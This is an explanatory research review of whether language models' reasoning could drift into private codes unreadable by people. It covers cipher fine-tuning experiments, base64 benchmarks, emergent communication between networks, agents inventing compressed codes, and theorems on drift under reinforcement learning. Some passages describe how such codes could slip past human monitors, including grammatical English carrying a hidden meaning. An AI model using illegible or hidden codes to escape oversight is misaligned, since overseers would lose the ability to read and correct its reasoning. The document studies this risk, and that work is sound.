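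Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in ordinary characters, is more complicated than the name code. A computer stores "cat" as 24 bits, eight per letter. Base64 cuts those bits into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters, which gives "Y2F0". The groups don't line up with the letters, so no letter has a code of its own. Adding an "s" to make "scat" gives "c2NhdA==", which looks almost nothing like "Y2F0". A person could learn the name code in minutes but would struggle to do base64 in their head. The models' performance seems to have depended more on how familiar a code was than on how simple it was.

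Roger's training set was small. It had 80,000 passages of about 50 tokens each, or 4 million tokens, and the models went through it 40 times, for a total of 160 million. If he counted tokens after encoding, and each letter's name took at least one token, a passage held at most 50 letters, or about ten words. The whole set would then contain fewer than a million words of English, while Jia and colleagues used 10 million. Roger acknowledged that more data or a stronger starting model might change the result.

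Roger responds to the possible objection that translation programs can learn to convert one human language into another without any paired sentences. He points out that these programs can build on words that roughly match between the two languages. A denser private code might offer no such matches. The programs also use methods designed for learning to translate without paired sentences.

### Codes that appear only in the prompt

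Fine-tuning could adapt the weights of Roger's models to a new code, whereas a model that meets a code in its prompt has to work it out without that training. *Rashid* (2026) swapped the letters of well-documented languages, gave each result an invented name and presented it to models as a new language. The models couldn't undo the swap, even with step-by-step instructions. Roger's models handled this kind of cipher fairly well after fine-tuning, so a model that knows about a type of code may still need practice to read a particular example of it.

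*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested models on the grammatical features of 127 languages, using sample sentences with English translations. Google's Gemma 4 could name 64 percent of the languages from the original samples but none after the researchers enciphered the samples, so it could no longer answer the grammar questions from memory.

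With 128 enciphered sentences in the prompt, removing the English translations lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 3.5 points for Qwen3.6. Attaching the translations to the wrong sentences lowered it by 5.3 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both models were therefore using the match between each sentence and its translation, as Roger's account would predict. The effects are small, however, and because the questions were about grammar, the results don't show how well a model could write in the code.

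### How accurately models use base64

*Base64Bench*, a small benchmark from October 2025, measured how well models handle a code they already know. It has 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to long runs of random characters. Each model had to encode every string and decode its encoded version, without tools and with little or no written reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 percent of the answers exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, got 65.8 percent. Many of the errors were slight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6 percent when the benchmark also accepted answers at least 95 percent similar to the correct one. These figures are more than a year old, and the benchmark left out several of the strongest models of the time because they refused the task too often.

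The random strings help distinguish skill from memorization. A model may have seen the base64 form of "Hello World" many times, but it can't have memorized a new string of 130 random characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded such strings perfectly 42 percent of the time and decoded them perfectly 58 percent of the time, so it had apparently learned something like the procedure itself. If its errors were independent, those rates would mean about 99.3 percent accuracy per character in encoding and 99.6 percent in decoding.

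Even a model that encodes each character with 99.3 percent accuracy has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of encoding 1,000 random characters without a mistake. No model correctly encoded any of the longest random strings, which had 1,700 characters or more. Errors matter less in ordinary prose, because a reader can usually recover a word with one wrong letter.

Models with about 8 billion weights could do almost nothing in this test, and Llama 3.1 8B managed only some common words. Yet Roger found that a model of the same size from the previous Llama release coped with base64 after fine-tuning. Pretraining may teach a small model enough about base64 for fine-tuning to work, even if the model can hardly use the code beforehand.

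### Doubts about the name code

Roger says he did not run his experiments carefully, and he invited others to repeat them. The way the tokenizer split the names may have made the task harder. Names run together without spaces could break into fragments that obscure where one letter ends and the next begins. If each name was instead a single token, the model had to spell every word letter by letter, which is harder for language models than reading ordinary tokens.

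Roger had some evidence against this explanation. He had also trained models on base64 and on English with a space between every letter. The models learned both much more easily than the name code, even though both split into tokens about as badly as the names did, or worse. He couldn't explain why the name code was so hard, and said he might have made a mistake.

The training set-up may also have made the task harder. A language model stores a list of numbers to represent each token. If a model had to learn only the name code, it could give "Maria" the numbers it had stored for the letter c and change nothing else. To prevent this shortcut, Roger trained each model on several codes at once, with a label at the start of each passage to identify its code.

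He didn't check whether a model could find the shortcut when it was available, but he would have been very surprised if it couldn't. He thinks the difficulty lies in learning a strange code while keeping existing abilities. Someone who discussed the results with him suggested that switching between codes, rather than the code itself, might be the hard part. If so, a model trained on the name code alone might have learned it well.

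The better version of the test depends on the kind of drift. A model that reasons in a private code but still reads questions and writes answers in English has to switch between the code and English, as Roger's models did, but a model whose vocabulary changes gradually may never have to switch abruptly.

### Strings that only models can read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, got very different results by using models' responses to shape the code. They shuffled the words of an English sentence and added stray symbols. A program then repeatedly made small changes and kept those that made two models more likely to recover the original sentence. The encoded version of a sentence about a girl who collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 includes the fragment "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar".

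The researchers then gave these strings to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. Some questions were about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from general knowledge. The rest were 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

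| Text given to the model | Simple questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 88% |
| Strings found by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The strings also worked on models other than the two used in the search. But the models got more than half of the simple questions right even from shuffled text (last row), so much of their performance on those questions came from recognizing a few English words. The strings reduced accuracy far more on the mathematics problems, which require knowing what each number refers to.

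Duan and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. Removing a token from the original sentence usually changed it more than removing an added one, which suggests that the model largely ignored the noise. The internal state also moved closer to the one for the original sentence as the model processed the question, so the meaning doesn't come from the string alone. A question about starfish, for example, helps a reader piece together a jumbled sentence about starfish.

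These strings are therefore closer to badly garbled English than to a new language. Someone who picked out the English words could often guess the topic. Still, the strings show that a text can be far more legible to a range of models than to a person. This helps overseers who use models as monitors, but it is a problem for those who want to read the text themselves.

### Training on unreadable instructions

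In a separate experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The instructions were in shortened but ordinary English for one version and were strings found by the search for the other. GPT-4o then compared the two versions' answers to a standard set of requests. The models trained on the strings won 49.71 percent of these comparisons on average, with 50 percent being a tie.

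The answers in the training data were in ordinary English whether the instructions were ordinary or unnatural, so the models never had to write an unnatural string and could have learned much of how to answer well from the answers alone. The result therefore doesn't show that they learned the unnatural text as easily as English. On a broad set of other tests, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7 percent after training on ordinary instructions, 54.7 percent after training on the strings, and 51.6 percent after training with the instructions left blank. The content of the instructions made only a modest difference to this model, though the gap between ordinary and blank instructions was about 13 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

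Scores again fell more in mathematics. On GSM8K problems in ordinary English, the three models trained on the strings scored 9 to 13 points lower than those trained on ordinary instructions. They also scored lower than their counterparts trained with no instructions. Training on the unreadable instructions may have done some harm, but each condition has only one result, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

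Training helped models read the strings, but they still got most problems wrong. Duan and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems written this way, with solutions in English. On new problems in the same form, these models averaged 31.8 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for models trained on the same problems in ordinary English.

### Reading, writing and reasoning in a code

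A model that can read a code can't necessarily write it, because writing requires producing every symbol, while a reader can use context to fill in a damaged word. Most models in Base64Bench were better at decoding than encoding, and Roger's models produced gibberish in a code they had trained on for 40 passes. Duan and colleagues' tests didn't require models to write the strings they could partly read.

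Reasoning in a code is harder still, because the model has to keep track of the problem and write each step so that it can use it in the next. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models' accuracy on math problems can drop sharply when they reason in codes that are rare in pretraining data, even if they can accurately translate those codes into English.

Models have also had trouble with much smaller changes to how they write their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested 13 models on simple instructions for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply.

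Newer models have overtaken that result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. In the March study, it reduced one small open model's control by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's control increased during such training. OpenAI later reported that training on model-generated text can also increase control.

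A model's poor control over its style isn't strong evidence against drift, because training can change the model's habits even when the model can't change them on request.

### Whether rewards could teach a new code

Roger trained his models on examples of a code, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. He argues that his result still matters because, for the same amount of computing, a model learns far more from examples than from rewards. If a model barely learns a code from examples, it should learn it even less well from rewards.

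Roger supports this with a rough comparison of two DeepSeek models: V3, a pretrained model, and R1-Zero, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to V3. He guesses that what V3 learned couldn't be compressed much below 10 gigabytes, and that about a megabyte of R1-Zero's reasoning would be enough to teach another model what the reinforcement learning added. He estimates that each stage of training took roughly 10²⁴ operations, so by this measure pretraining taught about 10,000 times as much with a similar amount of computation.

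In a discussion of the experiments, a critic suggested a ratio of 100 and assumed that only a tenth of what reinforcement learning teaches would concern new ways of thinking or writing. Reinforcement learning would then need 1,000 times as much computing, or 10²⁷ operations, to match the language learning in a large pretraining run. With Roger's ratio, it would need 10²⁹.

Both ratios are guesses, and Roger's depends on a questionable measure. A megabyte of transcripts may be enough for a second model to copy a behavior that the first has already learned, but finding that behavior by trial and error is a different task, which is why the critic doubted the comparison. How much a model would need to learn is just as uncertain, since a useful shorthand might take far less than a whole language.

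### Codes a model might find for itself

Roger's critics made the more basic objection that he had picked an arbitrary, deliberately unfamiliar code, whereas reinforcement learning might lead a model to a code that suits it better than English does.

Roger agreed that his experiments couldn't rule this out, but said they were still some evidence. He argued that if models had learned the name code easily, we would have expected them to find other codes very easy too. Their failure should therefore make us expect codes in general to be harder for them, even if it doesn't show how much codes vary. This is reasonable for the average code, but reinforcement learning doesn't pick codes at random, and one very convenient code would matter more than many difficult ones.

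He then challenged his critics to name a code that is nearly absent from pretraining but that models learn easily without translations. Fully reversed English comes close, since Llama models fine-tuned on it predicted it about as well as normal English. But it keeps all the English words, so it hides little from anyone who notices the rule. Duan and colleagues' strings are harder for people to read and were fitted to models' own preferences, as the objection requires. But finding them took a search that directly rewarded recoverable meaning, and models read them less well than English. Neither code is both easier than English for a model and opaque to everyone else.

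One critic described how such a code might develop. A model could first switch languages between sentences, then use metaphors and puns drawn from several languages, and eventually build new words from parts of words in different languages. The model would have learned each piece in pretraining, but people who spoke all the languages might still need hours to untangle the result. This moderately convinced Roger, who came to see unreadable reasoning as somewhat more plausible. He still expected other models to follow most such reasoning, and forecast that reasoning would generally stay readable to existing models through 2026.

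He doubts more radical codes mainly because a model gains nothing by writing in a code it can't yet read, or by learning to read a code it doesn't yet write. Dropping small words or switching to another known language avoids this problem because the model can already understand the result, but assigning a new name to every letter doesn't.

A gradual change could get around this. If a model often invents slightly unusual words, training may also make it better at understanding them, which would let it invent stranger ones later. Roger accepts that many such steps could produce text the original model couldn't read, but he expects them to take a very long time, perhaps longer than the first training run of 10²⁸ operations. He also thinks extra computing would help less than it seems, because the steps have to happen one after another. A developer can have a model attempt many problems at once,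 but the model can't build on a new habit until training has established it.

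## Codes that networks develop when they communicate

Roger's critics suspected that a model might find a code that works better for it than any a researcher would pick. Small networks have developed codes for about a decade, in games that two networks can win only by communicating.

The standard game goes back to a 1969 book on convention by the philosopher David Lewis. One network, the speaker, sees an object and sends a string of symbols. Another, the listener, uses the symbols to try to pick the object out of a set of candidates. Both get a reward if the listener picks correctly. The symbols have no meaning at first, and nobody assigns them one. Some versions, such as the one in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), draw the two players from a larger population for each round.

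Suppose there are four objects, and each message consists of two symbols, which can be *a* or *b*. Here are two codes the networks might develop:

| Object | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

In the regular code, the first symbol always gives the color and the second gives the shape. In the irregular code, *a* as the second symbol means "circle" if the first symbol is *a*, but "square" if the first is *b*. Both codes identify every object, so the networks get the full reward with either one.

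There are 24 ways to give each object its own message, and 8 of them are regular, because there are two choices for which position gives the color, two for assigning the color symbols and two for assigning the shape symbols. Regular codes quickly become a much smaller share of the total as the game grows. With three colors, three shapes and three symbols, only 72 of the 362,880 codes are regular.

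Linguists call a code compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. In an early experiment, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*) put networks in a simulated two-dimensional world with colored landmarks. Each network could broadcast symbols to the others and had a private goal, which could require another network to go to a certain place. The networks developed a basic compositional language with a definite vocabulary and syntax. When they had no symbols, they pointed and guided each other instead.

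Other networks developed a compositional code only under further pressure. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one network asks about two attributes of an object that only the other can see. With 64 symbols available to each, the networks were always right about familiar objects but got both attributes right for only 26 percent of new ones. Under the tightest limits, with only four symbols for the answers, the code became compositional and that figure rose to 74 percent.

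### Long names for common things

Frequent words tend to be short in human languages, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks would develop it too. A speaker network had to name 1,000 inputs using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 13 percent of the time, and the rarest came up a thousandth as often.

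The networks communicated almost perfectly but gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message length, weighted by frequency, was 29.4 symbols. The same average for common English words is 3.7 letters.

The preference for length seems to come from the listener. Before training, speakers showed no tendency toward long messages, but the long messages that trained speakers produced were easier for untrained listeners to tell apart. Speakers also faced no penalty for extra symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort.

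They then added a penalty for length to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = communication error + α × message length

With α = 0.5, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and the most frequent inputs got the shortest messages, as in human languages. But fewer pairs learned to communicate, and when the penalty was too large, none did.

Codes can also become compositional because newcomers need to learn them. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that compositional codes were no better than others at describing new combinations, but that new networks learned them more easily. This fits Galke and colleagues' finding that networks do better with regular languages. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) uses this advantage by passing a code through successive learners.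 A code is under less pressure to stay regular if the two networks using it never have to teach it to a third.

### Speakers that start from English

All these networks started with no language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, instead used a speaker that was a recurrent network already trained to write English captions for cartoon scenes. The listener saw two similar scenes and had to pick the one the speaker was describing. In the main experiments, the two networks learned together. The researchers then replaced the listener with people and collected 400 judgments for each speaker.

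The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the harder pairs of scenes. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| How the speaker learned | Partner network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98 | 50 |
| Captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Captions, then reward | 82 | 62 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Captions and reward together | 94 | 71 |
| The same, with more weight on captions | 90 | 69 |
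| Reward-trained choice among a fixed captioner's sentences | 92 | 81 |
| The same, with a built-in model of the listener | 83 | 86 |

The first speaker's code worked almost perfectly for its partner but was useless to people. When a speaker learned captions first and then trained on reward alone, its grammar broke down and it produced strings such as "it is camping camping".

Words shifted meaning in a different kind of speaker, in which the captioner's weights stayed fixed. The captioner proposed 20 sentences for each scene, and a second component learned from reward which one to send. This speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". The evidence for such shifts is a few examples, and some may be mistakes by the captioner that happened to help the listener. People still understood this speaker at least as well as the captioner alone.

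Each remedy had a drawback. The KL penalty, which keeps the speaker's word choices close to those it learned from captions, restored most of the grammar. But people still understood the speaker less well than one that had never trained on reward, and most of the gain in the partner's success disappeared. Continuing to train on captions alongside the reward kept the partner's success high but did little to help people understand the speaker. Giving captions more weight made the sentences more fluent but no easier for people to understand. With 400 judgments, the two-point drop in people's success could be due to chance.

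Choosing among a fixed captioner's sentences worked best with human listeners, especially when the speaker also had a model of how the listener would respond. However, this limits the speaker to sentences the captioner would produce. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to do poorly with a more general model, such as GPT-2, whose sentences might not fit the situation. The comparison also favors this method, because the component that chose the sentence received both scenes, while the speaker trained on captions and then on reward received only the one it had to describe.

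The researchers also tried a listener that was trained on human captions and then kept fixed. This raised people's success from 69 to 75 percent for the speaker with the KL penalty, and from 81 to 86 percent for the speaker whose use of "tree" had shifted. It didn't help the speaker trained on captions and reward together, and it requires human descriptions to train the listener.

A private code can also consist of grammatical, accurate English, and a monitor that checked only for grammar and accuracy would find nothing wrong with it. In another test, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the scene. It once sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet its partner picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair were using the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. When only the component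 that chose the caption learned from reward, people picked the right scene 92 percent of the time and the partner 88 percent. When both networks' image-processing parts learned too, the partner rose to 96 percent and people fell to 88.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing how agents apply each term to the same events, then limiting them to terms on which they rarely disagree. This reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent in fine-tuned language models. But agents that all gave a term the same meaning would pass the test even if people didn't know that meaning, unless a person also took part.

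### Codes that researchers asked for

Large language models can write a code on request, without further training. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress documents for another language model and to ignore human readability. The models could mix languages and use symbols or emoji, as long as any language model could understand the result without a codebook. In a compressed court judgment, "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab" means the first defendant lent out its business qualification and is therefore jointly liable.

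Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of about 10 on the original passages and 177 on the compressed ones. University students answered questions less accurately about the compressed passages than about the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed highly accurate. That comparison used only ten passages, with three questions each.

In the main reported result, the compressed text kept 99.5 percent of the meaning, judged by answers to questions, at 27.9 percent of the length. In a larger test, six models read one another's compressed versions, and accuracy ranged from 74 to 99.5 percent of what the same reader achieved with the original. Most of the variation came from which model wrote the text. Moonshot's Kimi answered 69 percent of questions correctly from its own compressed text but 89 percent from GPT-5.4's. If Kimi had been writing in a private code, it should have read its own text best.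 More likely, it had left out or garbled information that no reader could recover.

The code also worked in messages between agents. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working together used 39 percent fewer tokens and kept 96.6 percent of their usual score on a research task.

These texts resemble the mixture of languages that one of Roger's critics imagined a model reaching gradually, but here the models produced it immediately. Sullivan and Koller note that such prompting only draws out an ability the model already has. It is therefore weak evidence that models would write this way without being told to. The same applies to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which prompted models that handle images and text to use special-purpose language and tested how well outsiders could follow it.

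Researchers can also train models to be brief and let the models choose the wording. People naturally shorten their descriptions when they refer to the same things repeatedly. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, had pairs of people describe abstract shapes to each other. The pairs settled on efficient, stable names that varied greatly from pair to pair. Language models tend to keep giving long descriptions unless they are trained to shorten them.

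Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models in simulated games. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of an image, and a listener model tried to identify the image from each. Training then favored the shortest description that worked over those that were longer or failed. When the speaker later described photographs to people, its messages became 41 percent shorter over a game, while people's success rose by about 15 percent. People also responded faster to it than to models without this training.

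Speakers needed to be rewarded for both success and brevity to develop short messages that worked. The messages of speakers trained for success alone grew 7 percent longer during a game, and when speakers were trained for brevity alone, a listener model's accuracy was close to chance. Chaabouni and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern in networks that started with no language, when they varied the penalty for length.

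The short messages stayed readable even though the reward did not depend on readability. This is probably partly because the listener had learned from human descriptions and did not change while the speaker trained, so the two could not drift away from human language together. People also saw the right answer after every guess, which let them learn each convention as it formed. A monitor that read only the last few messages would lack that history.

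### Codes that arise under pressure

Language models can also develop a code when long messages carry a penalty. In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues had one agent observe the symptoms of a fictional alien and another look up the treatment. The treatments changed every round, so the agents couldn't memorize them and had to communicate. Each character used up one second of the time they had to save the alien. The agents had either 2,000 characters or 150, and in half the settings they could also discuss their performance between rounds without that limit.

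With a budget of 2,000 characters, the agents kept using English. With 150 characters and the chance to talk between rounds, agents based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 developed codes with their own grammar and could use them to form and understand new expressions. Their messages had an average perplexity of about 1,700 under GPT-2, compared with 320 when they had the larger budget and no discussion. Clipped English would also raise perplexity, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as incomprehensible to people.

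The agents needed the discussions to develop new codes. An overseer who can read these discussions can see the agents agree on what their expressions mean. New agents learned the codes even without those definitions, by watching the messages and the actions that followed. Some weaker models that failed to develop a code could learn an existing one this way, so a monitor may not need to be as capable as the models it watches.

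These codes fall between those that researchers requested and those that arose without a request. Nobody supplied the new expressions, but the tight budget rewarded brevity and the agents could agree on expressions in their discussions. The private meaning that two networks developed for "Mike has a hat" while learning together is a clearer case of a code nobody requested, because the reward depended only on picking the right scene. In a chain of thought, the same network writes and reads the text, so training always changes the writer and the reader together.

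## How reinforcement learning can change the language of reasoning

RLVR rewards a model for a correct answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Sullivan and Koller ask whether this alone lets a model's reasoning move away from human language. They prove three theorems about what training permits, then compare small models trained by RLVR with copies trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

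The theorems concern what can happen, but other research on reinforcement learning suggests that models often stay close to where they started. The harder question is therefore when they move further away.

### Measuring drift from human language

People can respond to a prompt x in many ways. Write P(z, y | x) for the probability that a person would produce the chain of thought z and then the answer y, and π(z, y | x) for the probability that the model would. Sullivan and Koller define the model's language drift as the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the prompts people write:

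LD(π) = Eₓ [ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

They use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a problem allows only two chains of thought, one in plain English and one in a private shorthand, and both always lead to the right answer. People write the plain one 99 percent of the time, and the model writes it once in a million times. The drift is then

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.000001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.999999) ≈ 13.6 nats

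The model still earns the full reward. If it wrote the plain version once in a billion times, drift would rise to 20.5 nats. A monitor would hardly notice the change, because nearly all the reasoning would be in shorthand either way.

### What each kind of training permits

Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls from one model to the next. Their first theorem says that, for any starting model π₀, such runs have no upper limit on drift:

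sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

The proof constructs the runs. For each problem, it takes the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and follows it with the correct answer. Let π* be a model that always responds this way. Mixing it with the starting model gives

πₙ = (1/(n+1)) · π₀ + (1 − 1/(n+1)) · π*

As n grows, the reward rises toward its maximum while the probability of ordinary reasoning shrinks toward zero. Each tenfold drop in that probability adds about 2.3 nats to the drift, which therefore eventually exceeds any limit.

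Actual training doesn't have to follow this path. The "run" in the proof is a single jump from π₀ to πₙ, and the proof assumes that the network could learn any probability distribution. In particular, π* gives the right answer after a string that may have nothing to do with the problem. A real network often needs its chain of thought to work out the answer, and an arbitrary string wouldn't help. The theorem therefore shows that drift is compatible with the reward, but it doesn't show that a network can drift that far and still solve hard problems.

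Supervised fine-tuning is different because it scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Here a run is any sequence of models whose cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the training examples, never rises. The second theorem says that for a given starting model and source of examples, there is a finite number γ that drift can never exceed:

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ < ∞

In the example with two chains of thought, suppose the training examples match human usage and the model starts by writing each version half the time, which gives it a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats. Any model that wrote the plain version less often would have a higher cross-entropy, so the run couldn't produce one, and drift can never exceed 0.64 nats.

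The general bound can be far looser, because it depends on the largest ratio of any text's probability in human writing to its probability in the training data. If each of 100 tokens in a passage is half as likely in the training data as in human writing, the ratio for that passage is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The theorem also doesn't require the data to be in human language. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned models on scrambled English, and the models learned to predict it. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce an unnatural encoding, but only by training the model on examples that a developer can read beforehand. RLVR provides no such examples to inspect.

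### Whether limiting drift must cost accuracy

The third theorem has the most direct consequences for oversight. Let B(ε) be the set of models whose drift is at most ε, and R(π) the expected reward. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε)

The proof relies on people sometimes giving wrong answers. The best possible model always answers correctly, so it gives zero probability to some answers that people write, which makes its drift infinite. Any model within a finite drift limit therefore performs worse than the best model, but a looser limit lets it get closer.

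Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want RLVR to keep advancing the most capable models. Their conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, because the reward lost by limiting drift can be tiny. Suppose people solve a problem 90 percent of the time, and a model solves it 99.9 percent of the time while reasoning just as a person who reached the same answer would. The model's drift is only 0.37 nats. With drift limited to that level, a model could still come within a tenth of a percentage point of perfect accuracy without writing any strange sentences.

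High drift doesn't have to mean illegible reasoning either. A model that keeps repeating one clear English sentence would count as having drifted far, and so would a model that was much better than people at the task. Suppose people get a hard problem wrong 99 percent of the time, while a model gets it wrong once in a million times and, whenever it is right, reasons as a successful person would. The drift is again 13.6 nats, by the same calculation as for the private shorthand, with "wrong answer" in place of "plain English".

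Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the drift in this theorem. They reply that human reasoning on problems people can't solve mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that kept writing such reasoning but followed it with right answers would have to be using the words in a new sense. This argument holds for a model that reproduces the whole mixture of human attempts, including the failures. But a model could instead write the kind of reasoning that the rare successful person writes, or find a new argument and explain it in ordinary English. The measure doesn't distinguish new ideas from new language, since both result in text that people seldom write.

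The result also depends on putting human language first in the divergence. The reversed divergence, D(π ‖ P), penalizes text that people would be unlikely to write, rather than the absence of text they would write. If people solve a problem with probability p, a model that always solves it by their successful methods has a reversed divergence of ln(1/p). That is 0.11 nats when people succeed 90 percent of the time and 4.6 nats when they succeed 1 percent of the time. A limit of ln(1/p) already lets the model solve the problem every time, so raising the limit gains nothing, and the third theorem doesn't hold for the reversed divergence. The reversed divergence still detects private codes, since always writing a string that people would produce once in 10³⁰ times gives 69 nats.

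Developers who limit drift commonly do so with a KL penalty in the reversed order, using the starting model in place of human language. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces this penalty to 2017 work that aimed to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both orders on a small Qwen model and found that the reversed one worked better for mathematics. A strict penalty can still reduce accuracy, but the third theorem doesn't show that every such penalty must do so.

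### Why models often stay close to where they started

Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself. They cite *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, comparing reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the model's scores on unrelated tests barely changed as it improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell much more for a similar improvement.

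Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own text for training. They prove that, under simplifying conditions, training produces the model closest to the starting one, as measured by the reversed divergence, among all models that always succeed. Supervised fine-tuning uses text chosen by someone else, so it can pull a model toward text very different from what it would write itself.

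This is compatible with the theorems. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can take a model arbitrarily far from where it started, given any choice of training data. Sullivan and Koller conclude that it can't take a model arbitrarily far from human language when the data is fixed in advance. They also consider every path that reward would permit, whereas *RL's Razor* concerns the path that training tends to take.

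*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning did less damage to other skills in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. However, both teams measured forgetting by accuracy on other tasks, and a model could keep all those skills while writing stranger chains of thought on the problems it trained on.

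*Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model's token predictions on mathematics problems before and after RLVR. After training with DAPO, a form of RLVR that has no KL penalty, the model's predictions were nearly identical to the original's at more than 83 percent of token positions. With a more restrictive method, the figure exceeded 98 percent. Even where the predictions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

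These figures may understate a change in style. Both models predicted each token from the same preceding text, which the RLVR-trained model had written. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the original model might also predict odd phrasing once a passage had begun with it. Consistent with this, the two models' predictions differed most near the start of responses.

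Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, report a similar contrast inside the network. They identified about 5 percent of a Qwen model's internal channels as essential for fluent text. Removing them raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random channels raised it only to 35. Supervised fine-tuning changed which channels belonged to this group more than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning largely preserves the parts of the model that produce fluent text, though fluent text can still use words in unusual ways.

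Reinforcement learning could still take a model far from its starting point if training can't teach it to answer correctly after reasoning in plain English. Suppose the private shorthand always leads to the right answer, plain English does so half the time, and the model starts by using the shorthand once in a million times. If training can teach the model to answer correctly after plain English too, the fully successful model closest to the starting one uses the shorthand only about twice in a million times.

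But suppose training can't get plain English to work more than half the time. If the model repeatedly samples responses and learns from the correct ones, the odds that it uses the shorthand double each round. After 20 rounds, it uses the shorthand about half the time. So the outcome depends on whether training can improve the model's existing way of reasoning enough to solve the task.

The model must also produce the shorthand before training can reward it. If it makes 128 attempts at each problem, a shorthand with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt appears about once every 8,000 problems. An odd phrasing that the model already uses occasionally is therefore much more likely to be the starting point than a complete private code.

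### The experiment with three small models

Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of learning to solve new kinds of problems. When a model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR only has to make its successful behavior more frequent, which they call sharpening. When the model can't yet solve the task, it has to learn new behavior, and it may start using language in new ways as it does.

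To test this, they trained three base models, which had only been pretrained: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. In separate runs, they trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 training runs.

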